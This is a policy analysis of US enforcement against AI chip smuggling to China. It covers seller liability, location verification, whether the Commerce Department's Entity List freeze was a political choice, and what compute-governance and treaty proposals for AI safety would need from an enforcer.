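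### Why a seller might prefer not to know

Because a seller's liability depends largely on what it knew, a seller that investigates thoroughly may lose an order and learn something that makes the sale illegal. Deliberate ignorance is no defence, but prosecutors have to prove that it was deliberate, which is difficult if the seller followed its usual routine.

An example shows how liability could change this. Suppose a seller would make $10 million on a $100 million order, and there is a 5 percent chance that the buyer is a smuggler. A thorough check costs $200,000 and exposes half of all smugglers. On average,

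cost of the check = $200,000 + (5% × 50% × $10 million) = $450,000

The second part is the profit lost by refusing smugglers. If the seller faces no penalty for innocent mistakes, it saves money by skipping the check. Now suppose it must pay the value of the order whenever investigators trace diverted chips back to it, and that they trace a quarter of them:

penalty avoided = 5% × 50% × 25% × $100 million = $625,000

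The check is now worthwhile, but it would not be worthwhile if investigators traced only 10 percent of diverted chips, because the expected penalty avoided would fall to $250,000. Liability therefore works better with serial-number records, which help show who sold a chip that is found in China.

Strict liability would also punish careful sellers whom a skilled smuggler had deceived, and they might respond by refusing every small Asian customer. Congress or BIS could instead require specific checks for large orders and fine sellers that skip them, whether or not the chips are diverted. BIS could then prove a violation from the seller's own files. The fines would mainly affect large companies, because a small reseller with few assets could close before paying.

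Nvidia's new chief compliance officer could help if given authority to stop sales. The company says the officer will report to the chief executive and the board. Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*, notes that the post was first meant to answer to a board committee. That would have protected the officer better from sales pressure, because a chief executive has to care about revenue as well as compliance. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling". That is true, particularly when other companies put the chips into servers and resell them, but Nvidia can make its partners keep better records.

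### Intelligence and trade data

Chung proposes that BIS bring in about ten intelligence specialists from agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency, who could map smuggling routes and look for Chinese owners behind foreign companies. Chung also wants licensing officers to see the Treasury's information on suspicious payments. That information might have revealed the matching payments in the Hao Global case, which would not have appeared in any licence file or customs form.

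The specialists would need secure rooms and classified computers. Chung suggests borrowing these from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence until Congress pays for permanent ones. He would also declassify some warning signs, such as the ways smugglers name shell companies, so that sellers could recognise them. Companies may hesitate to give BIS confidential records if intelligence staff work in the same office, so he proposes keeping them separate from the staff who deal with industry.

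Trade data would cost less to use because BIS already has access to US export declarations. A program could flag suspicious patterns, such as the repeated "adapter" declarations in the New Jersey case. Analysts could also compare foreign customs records, as Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis did. Such records point to a route but usually don't identify a particular smuggler, and an agent still has to find the shipment.

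### Choosing between them

The table compares the measures. The time estimates assume that any necessary law or rule is already in place, and all but the one for location verification are rough.

| Measure | Main cost | Time to first results | Chips already abroad | Staff still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | One to four years | Only if owners install it | Investigators for silent or misplaced chips |
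| Random returns | A registry and secure storage at embassies | About a year | Yes, if BIS knows the serial number and owner | Trained embassy staff and investigators |
| Stricter customer checks and liability | Sellers' time and lost orders | Months | Only at resale | Auditors and lawyers |
| Whistleblower rewards | Payments to informants | Months | Yes, even in hidden warehouses | Agents to test tips |
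| Intelligence and trade data | Under $5 million a year for ten specialists | Months | Yes, but usually only as leads | Analysts with clearances, and agents |

Customer checks and trade data could start soonest, and better checks can stop chips before delivery. Location verification would take longer but could monitor far more sites than officers can visit. If it covered 2,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them each month, it would produce 240 false alarms a year. At two weeks of work each, these would occupy about ten agents, while visiting every site twice a year would take about 33 officers at the 2024 pace. The saving would disappear if false alarms were three or four times as common.

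These measures depend on somebody acting on the findings. In the Megaspeed case, a location alert would have added to the evidence without forcing BIS to make a decision. Sellers can refuse an order without waiting for the government, and BIS could similarly write its licences so that if a customer cannot account for a set share of its chips, deliveries stop until it does. An official who wanted deliveries to continue would have to sign an exception.

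## Whether weak enforcement is a political choice

Former State Department official Chris McGuire calls "the lack of enforcement of export controls" the real scandal of the Megaspeed affair, according to Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony*. The Commerce Department responded that it acted "strictly by the book", as quoted by Public Trust Tracker. Both positions have support, partly because they concern different decisions.

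The claim that weak enforcement is a political choice is easier to test in a narrow form. This version requires that someone with power over money, priorities or individual cases knew they had a stronger option under the existing rules and turned it down, and that more chips reached China as a result.

This leaves out changes to the rules themselves, such as the decision to license H200 sales and the suspension of the rule on listed companies' affiliates. That suspension was half of a bargain. China suspended its own export restrictions on rare earths at the same time, after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea (Jones Day, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls*, 2025). Democratic senators complained that a trade deal had suspended BIS's ability to enforce controls on key technologies (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez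 Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*). If they meant this bargain, they overstated it, since BIS suspended one rule for a year and kept its powers over the rest.

Whether weak enforcement is a political choice also depends on why it is weak. It can result from neglect, when nobody in authority pays enough attention to make a decision, or from deliberate restraint, when an official knows what stronger enforcement requires but holds back for some other purpose, such as a trade deal. Officials can also disagree honestly, for example about whether agents should spend their time on AI chips or on parts for Russian missiles.

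### How a rule can weaken while its text stays the same

The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls it "drift" when a policy's effects change because nobody updates it as circumstances change. Drift can be deliberate, since opponents of a policy often find it easier to block an update than to win a repeal. The chip controls drifted in this sense in 2024 and 2025, when Congress held BIS's budget flat while smuggling grew, weakening the controls without any member having to vote for that.

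Who runs an agency may affect enforcement more than its budget does. In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), Dan Wood and Richard Waterman examined the output of seven US agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years. All seven responded to political pressure, and appointments had more influence than budgets, legislation or reorganisation. An agency head can drop a case quickly, while a budget cut takes months to affect investigators.

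Courts rarely correct an agency's decision not to enforce. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. That usually leaves Congress to find out why an agency did nothing.

### Too little money or too little planning

Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues in CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* that enforcement is underfunded. He compares the $2.5 billion at stake in the Super Micro case with the $122 million a year that Washington spends on enforcing export controls. He also notes that the law restricts exports but does not stop Chinese firms from buying chips inside the United States, so agents often have to intercept the chips as they leave the country.

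If enforcement is weak mainly because of a shortage of money, we would expect it to be weak for every kind of product and under presidents of both parties, and good leads to wait until an agent is free. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. BIS agents have several times as many cases as their FBI counterparts, and the Megaspeed investigation was already slow before Trump returned to office. Congress then granted about two fifths of the funding increase BIS requested for 2026.

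It is hard to say whether Congress neglected BIS or gave other things priority. BIS is a small item in a bill that funds several departments, and the negotiators may not have discussed chips. But Kessler had told them in June 2025 why he wanted the money, so ignorance is a poor excuse for the 2026 figure. The White House deliberately withheld $20 million in March 2025, but that was emergency funding, and the decision may have had nothing to do with smuggling.

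GAO criticised BIS for lacking a long-term staffing plan, which is a different weakness from a lack of money. It did not conclude that BIS had enough money. If poor planning is the bigger problem, a large funding increase would achieve little until BIS worked out where to put people. Nobody can test that yet because BIS has not received such an increase.

Neither explanation accounts for the pause in Entity List additions. According to GAO, BIS added 185 parties in 2013, when it had 403 funded positions, and 465 in 2023. It had about 630 positions but added no parties between 9 October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing on 23 November 2026. A listing needs a committee vote and a short published rule, and BIS had produced hundreds a year with fewer people.

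### Holding back for trade talks

If officials held back on purpose, we would expect cheap measures to have gone unused, inaction to have coincided with diplomatic events, and enforcement to have increased once the politics changed. All three happened to some extent.

In July 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight sources, reported that BIS had been told in recent months to avoid tough moves on China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025). Trump wanted a meeting with Xi and, according to Engadget's *Trump temporarily drops export controls to smooth negotiations with China*, feared that China would further restrict exports of rare earths and magnets. Twenty security experts and former officials objected to the freeze.

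*美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026) summarises a June 2026 Reuters report in which two people said the interagency committee had approved adding a large group of Chinese chipmaking and AI companies to the Entity List, but Commerce had not acted. Another source said Kessler had been trying since late 2025 to keep Chinese companies off the list to avoid worsening trade tensions. BIS did not answer these claims directly. It said it used many tools every day, including the Entity List, although it had not added anyone to the list for eight months.

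If Reuters's sources are right, Commerce could decline to publish the result even when other departments won a vote. This could explain how it delayed the Megaspeed listing that they wanted.

The timing is also consistent with a political choice. The last additions came a few weeks before the truce with China, and Philip Luck, a researcher at CSIS, told Reuters that the gap was the longest in more than a decade. Activity resumed within days of Jensen Huang's resignation in November 2026, though BIS had the same staff and budget as in October. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), described that month's chip rule as a sign of the Huang affair's influence on policy.

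But the freeze went further than trade talks with China required. BIS could have kept listing traders outside China who supplied Russia or Iran, but it listed nobody. Licensing also slowed, with the average processing time rising from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to a letter Senator Elizabeth Warren sent on 29 July (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, about 20 percent fewer than the average for 2019 to 2023.

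Slow licensing is an odd result if Commerce's leaders mainly wanted to please exporters. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an article by Imran Khalid for Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a survey of American companies facing such delays. The companies wanted BIS to work faster, and 82 percent said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order.

Part of the inaction seems to come from delays at the top of the agency. Warren cites reports that Kessler holds up applications while he reviews large numbers of documents himself. Former officials also complained to Politico about slow decisions and a stalled agency. The White House replied that anonymous attacks from former officials only proved that Kessler was decisive and valuable, according to TechNews' *美媒：美監管機構未盡責，數千高階晶片恐流向北京* (2026). Staff departures may also have contributed. Warren says the Commerce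 Department as a whole lost about a fifth of its staff, but she had to ask how many people had left BIS.

The evidence for deliberate restraint comes mostly from unnamed sources, some of whom had lost an argument inside the government. It is still fairly good, because the *Financial Times* and Reuters reported similar instructions a year apart, and the empty Entity List is public record.

A president might have good national security reasons for choosing this kind of restraint. China controls minerals that American arms, car and chip companies need, so delaying a listing might protect the supply of magnets for missiles. Burnham wants Washington to keep enforcement out of its talks with Beijing altogether, and warns against dropping prosecutions in exchange for trade concessions. Prosecutors do not seem to have done so, since they brought the Tampa and Houston charges in the two months after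 the truce.

The freeze probably weakened the AI chip controls less than one would expect from the number of companies it spared. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek already needed a licence for advanced AI chips because of where they are based. Listing them would mainly have cut off other goods, including, for some companies, chipmaking equipment. For AI chips, the freeze mattered most for companies outside China whose ownership was unclear, and Megaspeed is the only large one known to have been proposed for listing.

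### Tougher on companies than on China

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Commerce and the Justice Department probably based their later claim of an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration on these figures, which cover only one year of each administration. The Seagate fine made the 2023 total much higher than the 2024 total, so penalties rose by at most 8 percent between 2023 and 2025.

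He also said that BIS had already imposed twice as much in administrative penalties in 2026 as in 2025. Double the 2025 total of $324 million would be $648 million, but the two big settlements of early 2026, with Applied Materials and Bosch, come to $288 million. He may have been using a narrower category or counting settlements that drew less attention.

The budget requests are better evidence of good intentions. The administration has asked for large increases two years in a row, and the advocacy group ARI praised its "consistent advocacy" for BIS. Officials who wanted weak enforcement in general would be unlikely to ask Congress to more than double the enforcement staff.

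The same officials can request a record budget for enforcement and still keep the Entity List frozen. The largest fines since 2025 fell on American and German companies, mostly for old sales. Such fines do Beijing little harm, while listing a Chinese company invites retaliation. Even with new agents, the secretary still controls the most sensitive decisions. This pattern suggests that the administration is willing to punish Western sellers but reluctant to do anything that might upset a trade deal or stop a very large sale.

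In March 2025 Kessler promised "a massive increase in enforcement" with a focus on valuable cases, including Chinese companies located outside China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues* (2025). He can be judged by that promise. Megaspeed fit the description almost perfectly, but BIS did not list it until November 2026.

Republicans have complained too. In March 2026 Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to apply parts of their Chip Security Act before Congress passed it (*Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, Senator Cotton's office, 2026). Lutnick therefore knew that members of his own party thought he had stronger options. At the July hearing Huizenga pressed Kessler on the guidance that let data centres keep chips they had already received, and the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected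 to using controls as leverage in trade talks, according to Legis1.

Such complaints predate this administration. Senator Cotton had accused Commerce under Biden's secretary, Gina Raimondo, of "fealty to the China lobby", from its leaders to its junior officials (Cotton's office, *Secretary of the China Lobby*). The department both promotes exports and restricts some of them, which may make it cautious under any president. But this double role can't explain why additions to the Entity List stopped, because Raimondo's BIS added 465 parties in a single year.

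### Whether smuggling would continue anyway

Some smuggling would continue despite any plausible increase in enforcement staff, because buyers in China pay up to twice the server maker's price and a smuggler needs only one careless or dishonest seller. But smuggling could still fall substantially without ending, so the fact that some would remain is little evidence of whether officials chose to limit enforcement.

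Another argument is that smuggling matters less now that Chinese companies can buy H200s legally. If so, legal chips should replace smuggled ones, and the price premium for smuggled H200s should shrink. Legal shipments started slowly. Kessler told the July hearing that very few H200s had shipped, although BIS had approved about $10 billion in licences, according to Legis1. At $30,000 each, that would buy about 330,000 chips, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had arrived by autumn.

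Khalid's point about foreign suppliers applies to many industrial goods, but much less to the newest AI chips. Companies pay smugglers' prices for those chips, which they would not do if they had a good Chinese substitute.

### Warren's demands for documents

Several of these questions depend on what officials knew and when. The Export Control Reform Act gives Congress an unusual way to find out. Commerce must hand over information obtained under the export rules if the chairman or senior minority member of the relevant committee requests it. Warren, the senior minority member of the Senate Banking Committee, invoked the law in a letter to Kessler dated 17 July 2026. She made the letter public six days later in the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

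In her letter, which is on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Warren asks for six sets of documents by 7 August. They include everything BIS told companies in writing about sales to Chinese-owned buyers after it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, licence records for chips covered by the foundry rule, and the quarterly reports that chip factories must file. She also asks for every draft of the June guidance and any assessment of whether non-enforcement had disabled the foundry rule.

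If those assessments show that BIS staff warned of the gap before May 2025, its leaders accepted the risk knowingly, but if the first assessment dates from June 2026, the gap began as a mistake. Warren suggests it was a mistake, writing in her letter that the administration "inadvertently" removed the licence requirement. Her stronger complaint is that BIS left the gap open after outside experts pointed it out.

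Warren's letter of 29 July asked for answers by 12 August. Its questions included how many people have left BIS, whether Kessler reviews licence applications himself and whether the committee that controls the Entity List still meets. No reply to either letter appears to have become public by early December. Commerce may have answered privately, and its silence towards a leading opponent of the president is weak evidence of anything. As a minority member, Warren cannot issue a subpoena on her own. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, has more leverage. On 1 December he told Commerce to preserve records that overlap with those she sought.

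### Which decisions were choices

The answer varies from one decision to another.

| Decision | Who decided | Most likely explanation | Effect on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat BIS budget in 2024 and 2025 | Congress and two presidents | Neglect | Slower investigations |
| Smaller increase than requested for 2026 | Congress | Neglect or different priorities | Fewer agents from late 2026 |
| Non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule | Commerce | Open disagreement with the rule | Locally owned buyers in Southeast Asia escaped licensing |
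| Gap in the foundry rule | BIS | A mistake, then inaction after warnings | Unknown |
| No additions to the Entity List for 13 months | Commerce | Deliberate restraint, made worse by a bottleneck | Small for companies in China, possibly large for intermediaries |
| Waiting to list Megaspeed after June 2025 | Commerce | Probably restraint, though prosecutors may have asked for delay | Possibly large |

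The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule is the clearest example of officials choosing to set aside a rule that was still in force, though they announced the decision openly and gave their reasons. The two Entity List decisions come closest to the critics' charge, because officials declined to take stronger action that was inexpensive, legal and already under consideration.

The charge is weakest on the last part of the test, the effect on how many chips reached China. Smugglers moved a great many chips in 2024 and early 2025, before most of these decisions, when the main obstacles to enforcement were a small staff and rules that let locally owned buyers order freely. Nobody has shown how many chips reached China because of the later restraint, though the number could be large if the $7.5 billion allegation against Megaspeed is true.

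### What AI safety plans need from an enforcer

Some researchers want governments to use chip controls to slow or prevent the development of AI systems that people could not control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains the appeal of restricting chips. Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of chips, which governments can detect, count and withhold, and a handful of companies dominate the supply. None of this is true of algorithms or data, which anyone can copy.

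The amount of smuggling such a plan can survive depends on its aim. A plan to keep China's AI companies behind American ones, so that the leaders have time to work on safety, can tolerate some leakage. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 35 percent of the computing power in China at the end of 2025. If that computing power doubles every year, losing 35 percent of it would set China back by

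log(1 ÷ 0.65) ÷ log(2) ≈ 0.62 years

or a little over seven months. This is only a rough guide, because Chinese companies would have rented or made more chips if they had been unable to smuggle them. Still, seven months is a large part of any lead that such a plan could hope to protect.

A plan to keep dangerous systems out of everyone's hands needs much tighter control of chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare advanced chips to the material in nuclear weapons. They want governments to know where the chips are and to keep large numbers of them away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Even Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggling into China, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, is far too high for the chips to count as under control by the standard applied to nuclear material.

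The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, has proposed a stricter scheme. Its draft treaty of 2025 would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and put any cluster larger than 16 H100s under monitoring. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and real training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that. With 1,000 H100s, a run at the limit would take

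10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

or 29 days. The 74 servers that allegedly reached China in the Keelung case would do it in less than a month, if each held eight B300s and a B300 equals at least two H100s. One medium-sized smuggling case would be enough to break the treaty's main limit.

Plans that rely on today's US export controls assume an enforcer that does not exist. BIS has no registry of where exported chips are and cannot identify remote users without a foreign operator's records. Its leaders may also hold back when enforcement gets in the way of a trade deal. The treaty proposals are less open to this criticism because they would set up their own inspections. Enforcement might also be easier under a treaty. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China today, so Chinese police have no reason to look for them, but they would have one if Beijing wanted to keep the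 treaty.

Governments could also track chips at the factory, where they are easiest to count. A few factories make almost all of the most advanced chips, so a small team could record each one before it reached a reseller. This would help track future production, but it would not find the chips already smuggled into China. A government that secretly kept some of those chips would gain more from cheating if everyone else had stopped.

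A treaty would not remove the reluctance to act that delayed the Megaspeed listing. If inspectors found signs of an undeclared data centre in China, American officials would know that a public accusation could wreck the treaty and any accompanying trade deal. They could always ask for more evidence, and each month of delay would allow time for another training run. The treaty could reduce this danger by fixing the response in advance, such as a halt to chip deliveries within 30 days unless the country opened the site to inspectors.
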